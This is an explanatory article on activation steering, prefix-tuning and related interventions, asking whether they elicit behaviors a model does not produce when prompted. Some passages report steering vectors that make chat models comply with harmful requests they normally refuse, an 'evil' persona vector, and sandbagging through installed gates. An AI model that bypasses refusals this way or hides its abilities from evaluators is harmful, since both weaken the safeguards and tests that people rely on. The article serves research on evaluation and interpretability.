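# Can internal interventions elicit behaviors a model does not spontaneously produce?

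## What it means to elicit a behavior from inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text by computing how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. People usually learn what such a model can do by prompting it, which means typing an instruction or a question and reading the reply. Researchers can also leave the prompt unchanged and intervene on the network itself, either by editing the numbers that pass through it while it runs or by retraining it. These internal interventions sometimes bring out behavior that the prompt alone did not. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, but when an intervention produces new behavior, it is often unclear whether the model had the ability beforehand.

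In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) asked a chat model for the sum of 1 and 1 but began the model's reply with "The answer is 3." The model ended its turn there. When the same wrong answer was in the user's message instead, the model pointed out the mistake and gave 2. The model did not check its own arithmetic, although it evidently could do the sum.

### From a prompt to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from one token's vector to another's, and a small network that works on each vector separately.

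Both components read the vector, compute something and add the result back in rather than overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. The paper compares it to a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds persists unless a later layer deletes it. Editing the stream is therefore worthwhile, because a researcher who adds something at layer 13 changes the input of every layer after it.

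After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score per token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. A token with logit z gets probability e^z divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

Since e^z is positive for any finite z, no token has a probability of exactly zero, and neither does any finite text. But a text can still be too improbable to appear in practice. A reply of twenty tokens, each with a probability of one in ten, turns up on average once in 10^20 samples. Many experiments, including Tsui's, also run the model at temperature zero, where it always emits the most probable token. A correction with a probability of 40% will then never appear if a single alternative is more likely.

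### Building a steering vector and adding it

Activation steering means adding a vector to the residual stream while the model runs, without changing the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a steering vector as a direction that shifts outputs towards a targeted behavior when scaled and added to an activation.

Researchers usually find a steering vector by subtracting one average from another. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) used questions that each have one answer matching a behavior and one that does not. For honesty, the question might be whether the sky is often blue, with "Yes" as the matching answer. They appended each answer in turn, ran the model, and recorded the residual stream at the answer token in layer 13. The steering vector v is the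 average over the matching answers minus the average over the others. The subtraction should cancel whatever the two groups share, such as topic and grammar. Steering replaces the state h at that layer with h + m·v, where m sets the strength and a negative m pushes the other way.

As an invented example, suppose that the residual stream has only two dimensions. On two replies that contain a check, the model's states are (2, 1) and (4, 1), which average to (3, 1). On two replies without a check, they are (1, 1) and (1, 3), which average to (1, 2). The difference between these averages is v = (2, −1). On a new problem, the state is (0, 4). Suppose that no layers remain and that the next token can only be either "Wait", whose logit is the first number in the state, or a stop marker, whose logit is the second. Without steering, "Wait" has a probability of about 2%. With m = 1, the state becomes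 (2, 3) and the probability rises to 27%. With m = 2, the state becomes (4, 2) and the probability rises to 88%.

In a real model, many layers follow the edit, and the result is less orderly. Braun and colleagues found that the vector moved the answer in the wrong direction on about a third of their test questions. Methods also differ in where they apply the vector. Tsui edits a single token position in a single layer, whereas *VIAS* (2026), a method for steering towards several values at once, applies its edit at every step of the reply. A given strength m can be mild in one model and far too strong in another, because the typical size of the residual stream differs between layers and between architectures. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) therefore measures each edit relative to that size. In one of Tsui's tests on a Llama model, accuracy fell from 0.486 to 0.273 when the steering became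 too strong.

A researcher can steer a model by adding a fixed vector to its state or by amplifying a direction, which means multiplying whatever amount of that direction the state already contains. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) points out that amplification cannot induce a feature with no prior presence, because any multiple of zero is zero. Addition has no such limit, since h + m·v does not require the state to contain any of v beforehand. So if steering by addition only ever works on what is already there, the reason must lie in the model rather than the formula.

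### Steering beside prompting and training

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's possible behaviors to a landscape defined by its weights. A prompt sets the starting point, steering changes the path across the landscape, and fine-tuning reshapes the landscape itself. Steering is therefore easy to undo, unlike fine-tuning.

What each method adds from outside the model matters more for the question of elicitation. A prompt can contain facts, worked examples or the answer itself. Fine-tuning on demonstrations adjusts the weights until the model reproduces a set of example texts, which can teach it knowledge or skills it lacked. Reinforcement learning supplies no examples. The model produces attempts, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely, so training can't directly reinforce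 an attempt the model never makes.

Of the internal interventions, steering vectors seem to add the least information to a model. In their paper on *activation addition*, Turner and colleagues write that such edits give the model no extra task-relevant information, which would mean that a model that scores better under steering was already able to do so. They hypothesize an "elicitation overhang", meaning that nobody knows how to get all the relevant abilities out of these models. The premise that steering adds no task-relevant information is plausible for a vector computed as a difference of averages, because it is one fixed list of numbers for all inputs and cannot hold the answer to each problem. The premise is less certain for methods that optimize the intervention by training on a task, which Ostermann and colleagues also count as steering.

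The methods also differ in the access they need. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send inputs and read outputs. White-box access covers the weights, the activations, the gradients (which show how each weight affects the output) and the right to fine-tune. Intermediate forms of access include one in which testers can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its weights. Prompting needs only black-box access, while steering and fine-tuning need white-box access or this intermediate form. When the paper was published, outside auditors of the leading models had mostly worked without either.

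### Four reasons why a behavior does not appear

There are at least four possible explanations for why the model in the earlier example does not correct 1 + 1 = 3, and an internal intervention would mean something different under each.

Checking may be possible but rare, in which case someone who sampled enough replies would see the model catch a mistake. How many replies are enough depends on how often the behavior occurs and whether the test gives it any occasion to occur. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports 7,892 ordinary trials in which no model broke off an answer and began again. By the usual statistical rule, this is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 2,600. But the answers in those trials averaged 90.9 out of 100, so there was little to correct, and the absence of self-correction was weak evidence that the models were incapable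 of it. Self-correction did appear when the researchers used steering to disturb the models mid-answer.

Alternatively, training may have left the ability intact, but some feature of the situation switches it off. Tsui's experiments support this possibility. They place the same error in either the model's own reply or the user's message, and compare how often the model still reaches the right answer. The "blind spot" is 1 minus the ratio of accuracy in the first case to accuracy in the second. It averaged 64.5% across 14 models not trained for lengthy reasoning, and was 97% for Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school word problems. Ignorance cannot explain this gap, since the model fixes the same error when it appears in the user's message.

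Several different interventions reduced the blind spot. Tsui computed the average difference between the model's states in the two situations and subtracted it while the model was processing its own error, which in effect made the error look more like the user's. In most of the tests, corrections became more frequent as the steering strength rose from 1 to 3, while random vectors of the same length had little effect. Appending "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average but barely moved the model's state along the steering direction, so there seem to be at least two ways to elicit the corrections. Fine-tuning one of the models on 5,306 reasoning traces containing corrections cut the blind spot by 76.0%. Over 98% of those traces were not about mathematics, yet the model improved on mathematical problems, which is hard to explain if the training was teaching arithmetic.

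It is unclear how much a gate explains outside this design, because Tsui planted most of the errors. When mistakes that the models had made and not corrected appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. This gives a small lower bound on what the gate hides.

A model may also have the parts of a check but no connection between them. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) traced how four small models judge worked solutions such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." All four could compute 5 + 8 correctly every time, but they did so mainly in their higher layers. They judged the solution in their middle layers, where certain attention heads checked only whether the digits in the two sentences matched. Here the digits match, so the error could go unnoticed. One of the models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, got only about 12% of such cases right. When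 the researchers copied that model's state from layer 22, where the true sum was available, into layer 1, accuracy improved by around 81%.

Related work suggests that such unused answers are common. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a quantity off a model's internal state, on three-digit additions that a small model got wrong half the time. The probes recovered the first digit of the true sum with over 90% accuracy. The model, rather than the probes, probably computed this information, because the two numbers to be added were readable in early layers but the sum was readable only in deeper ones. Sun and colleagues cautiously interpret the state as holding partial and noisy information that the model fails to decode fully.

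It is debatable whether the repair in *The Validation Gap* counts as elicitation, because all the information came from the model but the researchers supplied the connection. The repair also wasn't steering in the ordinary sense, because the added state differed for each problem and contained that problem's answer.

Finally, the ability may simply be absent. A model that cannot add will not notice a wrong sum in anyone's message, and only teaching it to add will help. From the outside, a missing ability looks the same as an obstacle that nobody has yet found a way around. Tsui leaves open which of the two explains the errors that the models missed even when the user appeared to have made them.

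These explanations overlap. A gated behavior also looks rare if we only count samples, and a developer could deliberately install a gate to make a model perform below its ability on a test (sandbagging). Still, the explanations differ in which methods should elicit the behavior. More sampling should be enough if the behavior is merely rare, and a single fixed vector may open a gate, but it is not obvious that a fixed vector could replace a missing connection.

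### Three strengths of one claim

A common view holds that steering only reweights what a model could already do. People can mean at least three things by this.

On the weakest reading, steering only changes the probabilities of outputs. This is trivially true. Every text has some probability before and after the edit, so any change can be described as a reweighting. The same is true of fine-tuning, and even of replacing the model with another that has the same vocabulary.

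On a stronger reading, steering only alters the weight given to behaviors that the model already represents internally. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) come close to this claim in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, where they write that if a model does not represent a concept at all, no amount of steering will change its belief in that concept. They offer this as one possible explanation for why their vectors had no clear effect on some models, but did not test it separately. The stronger reading could be false, but it is difficult to test without first defining what counts as a representation. For example, the arithmetic models represent the correct sum and whether digits match, but it is unclear whether they represent "checking the sum". The usual way of building steering vectors also biases the evidence toward this claim. The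 vector is the difference between the model's average states on texts with the behavior and texts without it, which is useful only if those states already differ, so the method tends to succeed where the claim implies it should.

The strongest reading adds that steering works only when the behavior was already plausible for the particular prompt. Correcting a user's sum is plausible for these models, but correcting their own is much less so. If steering can make them correct their own sums from a starting probability near zero, the strongest reading is false, but the middle one could still be true. Tsui's results suggest this but don't settle it, because runs at temperature zero record only the most likely reply, and a correction that never appeared may have been almost as likely. A proper test needs the probability of the behavior before the edit and an agreed threshold for "plausible".

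This question matters to evaluators because tests for dangerous capabilities, which inform decisions about safeguards and release, often rely on how a model responds to prompts. If steering only brings out behaviors that prompting can also produce, thorough prompting and sampling should already find most of them. If steering can bring out other behaviors, a model can fail every prompted test and still have an ability that anyone with access to its weights could use.

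## The theory that steering shifts the odds among existing behaviors

Bigelow and colleagues give a mathematical version of the view that steering only reweights existing behaviors. They describe a language model as if it weighed two hypotheses about how to reply, one in which a concept, such as a particular personality, applies and one in which it does not. They call the probability of the first hypothesis the model's belief in the concept, and in their experiments they measure it as the probability of an answer that fits the concept. They use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to describe how prompts and steering vectors change this belief.

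### Evidence, priors and sudden jumps

The odds of a concept c are the probability that it applies divided by the probability that it does not. On a logarithmic scale, the odds after a prompt x are a sum:

log odds of c given x = log prior odds of c + log [p(x | c) / p(x | not c)]

The prior odds are the odds before the prompt. The last term, the log likelihood ratio, is positive when the prompt is more probable if c applies than if it does not, so examples of the behavior in the prompt raise it. For an ideal reasoner, each example would add the same amount. Earlier research found that each additional example adds less in real models, so Bigelow and colleagues model the total contribution of N examples as γN^(1−α), where γ and α are constants.

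Steering changes the prior instead. The derivation assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model stores each concept as a direction in its internal state and that the directions of different concepts are nearly perpendicular. If so, a simple classifier can read the log odds of c off the state h as v·h + k. Here v is the concept's direction, v·h measures how much of that direction the state contains, and k is a constant. With m·v added to the state, the same classifier gives v·h + k + m‖v‖². The extra amount is proportional to the strength m and does not depend on h, so steering should shift the log odds equally for every prompt. Real steering vectors only approximate the concept's direction, so the full model has a constant a in place of ‖v‖², and another constant b for the log prior odds:

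log odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α)

Suppose the log odds of a behavior start at −10, a probability of about 1 in 22,000. A steering vector that adds 12 brings them to +2, or 88%. The probability changes suddenly because equal steps in log odds produce very unequal steps in probability. If the researcher raises the steering strength so that the log odds increase by 4 each time, the probability goes from 0.005% to 0.25%, 12%, 88% and 99.8%. Someone who stopped after the first step and read twenty replies would probably conclude that the vector did nothing.

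Examples in the prompt can substitute for steering. With the invented values γ = 1 and α = 0.5, 100 examples raise the log odds of the behavior from −10 to zero, which is a 50% chance. If steering has already added 6 to the log odds, 16 examples are enough.

This account supports the claim that steering reweights concepts the model already represents. It does not support the stronger claim that the behavior must be plausible before steering, because a reply with a probability of 1 in 22,000 is not plausible in any ordinary sense.

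The formula also implies that steering cannot raise a concept whose prior is zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and adding any finite number to it changes nothing. (A similar formula, with the same consequence, describes reinforcement learning that penalizes departures from the original model.) In practice, a transformer never gives a text a probability of exactly zero, so the constant b is always finite. If the formula held at every strength, enough steering could then bring out anything. The more realistic obstacle is that the model may not represent the concept, which leaves no direction v to add and no way for the steering strength to change the concept's odds.

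### What the persona experiments tested

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, using 1,000 yes-or-no questions for each of five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism, and the belief that life has no meaning. Each question asks whether the model would say a certain statement. The researchers put between 0 and 128 questions in the prompt, already answered as the persona would answer them, and varied the steering strength. For each persona, they fitted the formula's four constants to the average probability of an answer matching the persona's at some steering strengths, then predicted that probability at the others.

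The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's behavior. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take for the persona to become more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. The overall fit was about as good for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and for two small models from other developers. The correlation was also high (0.96) for a task in which the model had to learn scrambled labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences, so the result is not limited to personas.

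These correlations are impressive, but they come from a fairly easy test. The researchers fitted the constants separately for each persona, so they did not test whether the formula could predict how a new persona would respond. Most of the strengths they left out of the fit also fell between strengths they had included. The formula describes averages over 100 randomly chosen prompts better than it describes single prompts. According to the derivation, the shift should be the same for every prompt, which is hard to reconcile with Braun and colleagues' finding that a vector moved the answer the wrong way on about a third of their test questions.

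The experiments by Bigelow and colleagues show how steering changes the odds of behaviors a model can already produce, but they could not have shown what happens when the ability is missing. The researchers deliberately chose behaviors that the model rarely showed but that a capable model could follow accurately, and they expected nearly perfect performance with at most 128 examples. For example, any model that can answer "Yes" can give a narcissist's answer to a yes-or-no question.

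The formula also holds only for moderate steering. The researchers tried strengths from −10 to +10, but the predicted pattern appeared only between about −3 and +3 for the first three personas and between −1.5 and +1.5 for the other two. Beyond some point, the probability of a matching answer drifted back to chance (50%), even when the prompt contained many examples. The paper attributes this to strong steering pushing the state outside the region where the concept's probability is defined. If that is right, there is a limit to how far each vector can shift the odds. A vector that can add at most 12 to the log odds would bring out a behavior that starts at −10 but not one that starts at −40, even if the model represents both.

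### What a learned prefix can change

Research on learned prefixes provides more evidence about absent abilities, because the researchers trained small models from scratch and knew what each had learned. A soft prompt is a series of vectors placed before the user's text as if they were tokens, although they need not match any word. Researchers train these vectors on a task while keeping the model's weights fixed. Prefix-tuning adds trained vectors at every layer. It is at least as powerful as a soft prompt because it can imitate any soft prompt, and soft prompts can imitate any text prompt.

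Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what a prefix does to an attention head. For each position in the text, the head computes a score for every position it can copy from, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and outputs a weighted average. A prefix adds one more position to this competition. If it takes a share A of the weight, every other weight shrinks by the factor 1 − A, and the output changes from t to

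(1 − A)·t + A·p

where p is a fixed vector that depends on the prefix and not on the text. Suppose that a head gives three words weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A prefix that takes half of the attention leaves them with 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The first word still gets twice as much as the second, and no prefix can alter that ratio within the layer. The prefix can only pull the output towards p, which is much like adding a steering vector.

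Petrov and colleagues trained a small one-layer transformer to sort digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91% of the time. Retraining all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while prefix-tuning left it at 0%. They then trained another small model on four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding 1 and adding 2) without indicating which one to do, so it did each about a quarter of the time. Prefix-tuning could make this model do any one of the four with at least 90% accuracy.

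A third experiment complicates this theory. After training a 40-layer model on the same four tasks, the researchers looked for a prefix that would make it sort the digits and then add 1 to each. The model had never seen this task, and the prefix raised its accuracy from 0% to 93%. On another new task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurred, a prefix reached only 1%. This second task was not inherently hard, since a four-layer model reached 92% accuracy on it with a small weight update called LoRA, but stayed at 0% with a prefix that had the same number of trainable values.

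A model can go from 0% to 93% on something it was never trained to do, without any change to its weights. Petrov and colleagues reasonably interpret this as a combination of existing skills, but that interpretation makes the theory harder to test. If "existing behaviors" include every combination of a model's skills, a large language model has an enormous number of them, and it is difficult to predict which ones a vector could bring out.

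It is also unclear how well the attention argument describes large models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, report that prefixes substantially change attention patterns in models with many layers. This is consistent with the algebra, because a prefix that shifts one layer's output changes the next layer's input, an effect Petrov and colleagues had already derived. The new evidence is thin, consisting of pictures of last-layer attention for single examples and a measure of the similarity between a model's internal states with and without a prefix, which fell from 0.88 to 0.80 as the prefix grew from 16 to 64 vectors. Still, the prefixes performed worse than LoRA, so changing the attention pattern is evidently not enough to learn a task. Wang and colleagues instead attribute the weaker performance to a trade-off in which a long prefix takes attention away from the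 user's text, while a short one has little influence when the text is long.

Other proofs that seem to give prefixes far more power rely on artificial weights that real training does not produce, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out. For example, Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer in which a single soft token can specify any mapping from one input token to one output token, but they chose the weights so that the model simply looks up its answer in that token. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) shows that when a single-layer transformer's weights are fixed in advance, there are sets of examples that no soft prompt can make it reproduce.

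### A task that no prompt could teach

Attention is not the only source of prompting's limits. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict coin flips. Each training sequence came from a new coin, whose chance of heads was a random number between 0 and 1. The best strategy is to start at 50% and move towards the share of heads so far. After 6 heads and 4 tails, the best estimate of the chance of another head is 7/12, or about 58%.

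The researchers then tried to adapt the networks to a world with only two equally common coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. After 6 heads and 4 tails, the second coin is 16 times as likely as the first, so the ideal prediction is 76%. Both coins fall within the range the networks were trained on, so neither has a prior of zero. But no prompt can turn the ideal predictor for random coins into the ideal one for these two, because any series of flips concentrates its estimate around a single value, and the new task needs two separate peaks with nothing between them.

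The experiments matched the theory. Soft prompts of 6 or 25 vectors improved the predictions but did not make them optimal. Retraining all the weights made them optimal, as did LoRA in the transformer. Adapting the networks to a single coin with a 20% chance of heads took only a soft prompt of six vectors, although no real sequence of six flips worked as well.

One result from the same paper counts against the idea that such vectors only select learned behaviors. Genewein and colleagues also gave soft prompts to an untrained transformer with random weights. The transformer came close to the ideal predictor for the two coins, although its performance fell quickly on sequences longer than the 50 flips used to tune the prompt. An untrained network has no learned behaviors to select, so the soft prompt must have used whatever the random weights happened to compute. The researchers say the limits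 of this mechanism are unclear.

### From prefixes to vectors in the middle of a network

None of these experiments used ordinary steering, and their results carry over only in part. The clearest difference concerns attention. The score that decides how much position i copies from position j has the form h_i·H·h_j, where H is a matrix of fixed weights. Suppose that a researcher adds a vector v to the state at every position just before an attention layer. Ignoring the rescaling that most models apply to the state at this point, the score becomes

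h_i·H·h_j + v·H·h_j + h_i·H·v + v·H·v

The last two terms are the same for every j, so they cancel when the head turns its scores into weights. The second term remains, and it adds an amount to each position's score that depends on the content there. If three words have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the head gives them weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. A vector that adds 3 to the third word's score changes the weights to about 24%, 9% and 67%. The head then copies mostly from the third word, a change that a prefix could not produce within a single layer.

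Steering is therefore less restricted than the prefix argument suggests, but the bonus it gives position j is still the same whichever position is doing the copying. Steering could make a head attend more to large digits from every position, but it could not directly add a rule that makes the preferred digit depend on the digit just written. Sorting in descending order seems to need such a rule, so a single vector would probably not have made the one-layer model sort correctly. Retraining can change H itself, so it does not have this limit. In a deep model, later layers transform the edited state in complicated ways, and we can no longer infer much from the algebra about which final behaviors are possible.

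The coin-flip limit is harder to apply to steering, because it was proved for prompts and steering can produce internal states that no prompt produces. A prompt can only supply evidence, whereas steering, according to Bigelow and colleagues, changes the prior, and the two-coin task needs a prior with two peaks. But steering also needs a suitable direction in the network's internal states. Genewein and colleagues plotted the states of their trained networks and found that the two main directions of variation tracked the number of flips so far and the balance of heads and tails. Moving the state along those directions would be like showing the network extra flips, and should fail for the same reason as a prompt. Another direction might work, as the untrained transformer suggests, but finding it would probably require training on the task rather than subtracting one average activation from another.

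### Why long tasks are different

The persona tests needed only one-word answers, but most abilities that matter to evaluators take many steps. Steering has one advantage over prompting on these longer tasks. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that if the answer is long enough compared with a text prompt, the prompt barely changes the average probability of the answer's tokens. The prompt may strongly affect the beginning of the answer, but its influence fades as the model's own output takes up more of the context. The influence of a steering vector added at every token does not fade this way.

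Errors compound over a long task, so steering that makes each step more reliable could look like it adds a new ability, even if the model could already do every step. Suppose a task has 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. It then completes the whole task only 12% of the time. If steering added 2 to the log odds of a correct step, each step would succeed 98.5% of the time and the whole task 74% of the time.

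The correct step is different each time. It might be writing a 7 at one point and carrying a 1 at the next, and a fixed vector cannot favor both directly. It can help with every step only if the model has something like a general direction for checking its work, which later layers turn into the right token for each step. Otherwise, the vector will raise the probability of whatever careful solutions have in common, such as phrases like "let me check that". The model would then sound careful but still get 10% of its steps wrong, and it would fail the task as often as before. If steering also distorted the calculation slightly, so that accuracy on each step fell to 85%, the model would complete the task only 4% of the time.

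## Steered internal states that no prompt produces

The limits discussed so far concern what steering may be unable to do, but steering may also produce behavior the model would never show on its own. An internal state is prompt-reachable if some text input would produce it without any edit. Adding a steering vector almost always pushes the model into a state that is not prompt-reachable. If a behavior depends on such a state, it tells us little about what a user could get by typing. It is much less clear how often behavior does depend on such a state.

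### Why a steered state matches no prompt

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proved that a steered state almost surely differs from every state that a prompt can produce. The proof starts from the fact that a prompt is a finite string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so all possible prompts could be written in one list. Each prompt produces a single state at a given layer and position. States are lists of real numbers, which vary continuously, so prompts reach only scattered points in the space of possible states.

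This is not yet a proof, because steering starts at one dot and moves by a vector computed from the same model, so its destination is not random and might be another dot. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues treat the squared distance between the steered state for one prompt and the natural state for another as a function of the model's weights. The two states collide when this distance is zero. For models with smooth activation functions, the distance is a real-analytic function, meaning it equals its Taylor series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. One choice of weights for which the states differ is therefore enough to rule out the first case, and the researchers construct one by hand. Randomly chosen initial weights then have zero probability of giving a collision, and an earlier result about transformers implies that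 this remains true after ordinary training.

A toy case shows why collisions are rare. Suppose a model has a single weight w, its states are single numbers, and prompts A, B and C produce the states w, w² and w³. The steering vector is B's state minus A's, or w² − w. Adding it to C's state gives w³ + w² − w. This equals one of the three prompts' states only if w is −2, −1, 0 or 1, and a weight drawn at random from a continuous range will almost surely be none of these.

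The theorem covers random vectors and the usual differences of averages, as long as the texts used to compute the averages vary in length and wording. A researcher can force a match at one token by using the exact difference between two prompts' states as the vector, but the states almost surely diverge at the next token.

### Searching for the missing prompt

Mishra and colleagues also looked for matching prompts for three small chat models (0.5 to 1 billion parameters) from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used one vector that makes a model answer requests it would normally refuse and another that gives it an "evil" persona, and they tested each vector on ten prompts.

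The researchers first applied an algorithm that recovers a prompt from the states it produced. The algorithm tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one whose state matches, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from natural states, but it found no match for steered states, even at the first token, in any model or for any prompt. When the researchers instead took the nearest token at each position, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model responded to it as it does without steering.

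This search only considers prompts of the same length as the original, so the researchers also tried adding up to 64 examples of the model complying with other requests. With 32 or 64 examples, the Llama model often stopped refusing, much as it did under steering. But its internal states were closest to the steered ones with no examples, and the distance grew as examples were added. In the other models, the distance increased only slightly. In a separate test, the Llama model copied a steered reply word for word when told to, but its states at those words still did not match the steered ones.

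### What an exact mismatch implies

The theorem is convincing, but the lack of an exact match between prompted and steered states is a weak condition. It would also hold for a steering vector a millionth of the usual length, which would hardly change any reply. A prompt could produce nearly the same behavior if its state were close enough to the steered one. In the two-dimensional example that introduced steering, the edit produced the state (4, 2), which gave "Wait" a probability of 88%. A prompt that produced (4.001, 2) would not match that state exactly, but the probability would differ by no more than about 0.01 percentage points. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close prompts can get.

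They also note that the theorem does not cover the rounding of numbers in real computers. Rounding undermines the comparison of sizes. If each number takes 16 bits, a state with 2,048 dimensions has at most 2^32,768 possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more 2,000-token prompts than that, so some must share a state. Counting alone therefore can't establish that no prompt reaches a particular steered state. It doesn't show that one does, either, and the search failed in a 4-bit version of the Llama model too.

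The distances are harder to interpret than the failed search. Adding 64 examples to a prompt changes its topic, its length and the position of every later word, all of which affect the model's state. The resulting state could be far from the steered state overall but match it in the few directions that matter for refusal. Comparing the states only in those directions would be more informative.

These experiments show that the same behavior can arise from different internal states, which counts against treating steering and prompting as the same internal process. They do not contradict the Bayesian account of Bigelow and colleagues as they tested it, since their formula predicts the probabilities of answers rather than internal states. And if many examples in a prompt make a model comply, then prompting can elicit compliance, whatever state steering produces.

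Mishra and colleagues compared steering with a simple text attack that needs no access to a model's internals. They used 572 harmful requests and counted a reply as a success if it contained no standard refusal phrases. In five of the seven models, the text attack's success rate was within seven percentage points of steering's. But in a Llama model with extra training to resist attacks, the text attack never worked, while steering succeeded 91% of the time. In that model, the effect of steering was a very poor guide to the effect of the text attack, though a cleverer text attack might have worked.

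### Editing a value that the model goes on to use

We can ask whether the model treats an edited state as a natural one, rather than whether the two states match. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests this with a task in which the model reads a series of moves and tracks a state with two parts. One part depends only on which moves occurred. The other is a hidden bit that also depends on their order, so the model has to update it step by step. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write down the state after every move.

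They then edited the residual stream at the token where the model had just written the hidden bit. The edit added the difference between the model's average states for the two values of the bit, restricted to 16 dimensions, and left the written text unchanged. If the text shows a 1 and the next move flips the bit, a model that relies on the text should write 0, while a model that computes from the edited value, 0, should write 1.

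The model followed the edited value 80% of the time under one set of rules for the moves and 91% under another, compared with only about 2% for equivalent edits in randomly chosen dimensions. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, the model's answer tended to change accordingly, so the edit was not just pushing the model towards a fixed answer. A Mistral model with the same training followed the edited value 93% and 94% of the time under the two sets of rules.

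The edited state is odd because the text shows one value and the activations hold the other. Yet the model usually took the next step that would be correct if the text had shown the value in the activations. So an edit can create a state that no prompt produces and still lead to behavior that a prompt would produce.

The same edit did not work in the original Qwen model or in a version the researchers had trained to give only the final answer, and both stayed at chance. The vector could only change a value used in a computation that the model already performed.

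### Steering far beyond the natural scale

Ordinary steering looked less like this. Shih and colleagues tested function vectors, a form of steering that adds the average output of a few attention heads on prompts demonstrating a task. A Qwen model had to put verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model had to translate English words into Spanish. Each test prompt contained ten examples with their answers shuffled, so that they no longer demonstrated the task. A second version had the correct answers.

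If steering recreates the state that the model naturally uses for the task, then copying the state from the correct prompt into the shuffled run should work, and so should a steering vector no longer than the natural difference between the two states. The researchers measured how much each edit raised the log odds of the right answer over a wrong one. As a reference, they copied the correct prompt's state at the last token in the chosen layer and every later layer, which made the model prefer the right answer on all 64 test prompts.

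| Edit to the shuffled run | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Natural state copied at all later layers (reference) | 100% | 100% |
| Natural state copied at one layer | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Steering vector at its usual strength | 54% | 82% |
| Steering vector at the natural scale | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Another task's vector, same length | 67% | −3% |
| Random vector, same length | 18% | −32% |

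Neither prediction held. In Qwen, the vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference, and in Llama they were 26 times as long. A vector for a different task did at least as well in Qwen as the one for the past tense, so a vector's success in that model is poor evidence that the model has entered a "past tense" state. Llama responded much more selectively.

The choice of layer may explain part of this. Shih and colleagues built the vectors from attention heads in the middle or later layers but added them at layers 7 and 8, and the model may not yet have worked out from the examples which task it is doing by then. If so, the natural states would differ very little, and copying one would transfer little. The large vector might then be supplying task information earlier than usual, rather than creating something foreign to the model. Shih and colleagues acknowledge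 that the natural task state could lie elsewhere or form later, and that they tested only one layer and one task per model, chosen because steering worked well there.

Other experiments in the same paper weaken this explanation. When the researchers subtracted the vector some layers after adding it, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted it late in the network. If the vector supplied the task early, we might expect the model to have absorbed it into its own processing before then. The researchers also asked the models to answer with arbitrary labels and then swapped which label was correct. The models adapted to the swap without steering, but the vector's effect did not change to match it.

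Even so, ten correct examples in a prompt are enough to produce both behaviors. The experiment shows that steering can produce a familiar behavior through an unusual internal state, but it doesn't show that steering can produce behaviors that prompting can't.

### Pathways that ordinary inputs leave idle

An intervention could also change the model's output through a part of the network that normally does nothing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) raised this possibility for subspace patching, in which researchers run a model on two inputs and copy part of its internal state, often a single direction, from one run into the other.

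Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that returns its input. It turns an input x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The first number has no effect on the output. The second could affect it but is always zero, so they call it dormant. Now suppose the input is 1, and we patch from a run with input 5 along a direction that mixes the first two numbers equally. The hidden numbers change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the right output for an input of 5, but it depends on the second number being 2, when that number is zero for every input.

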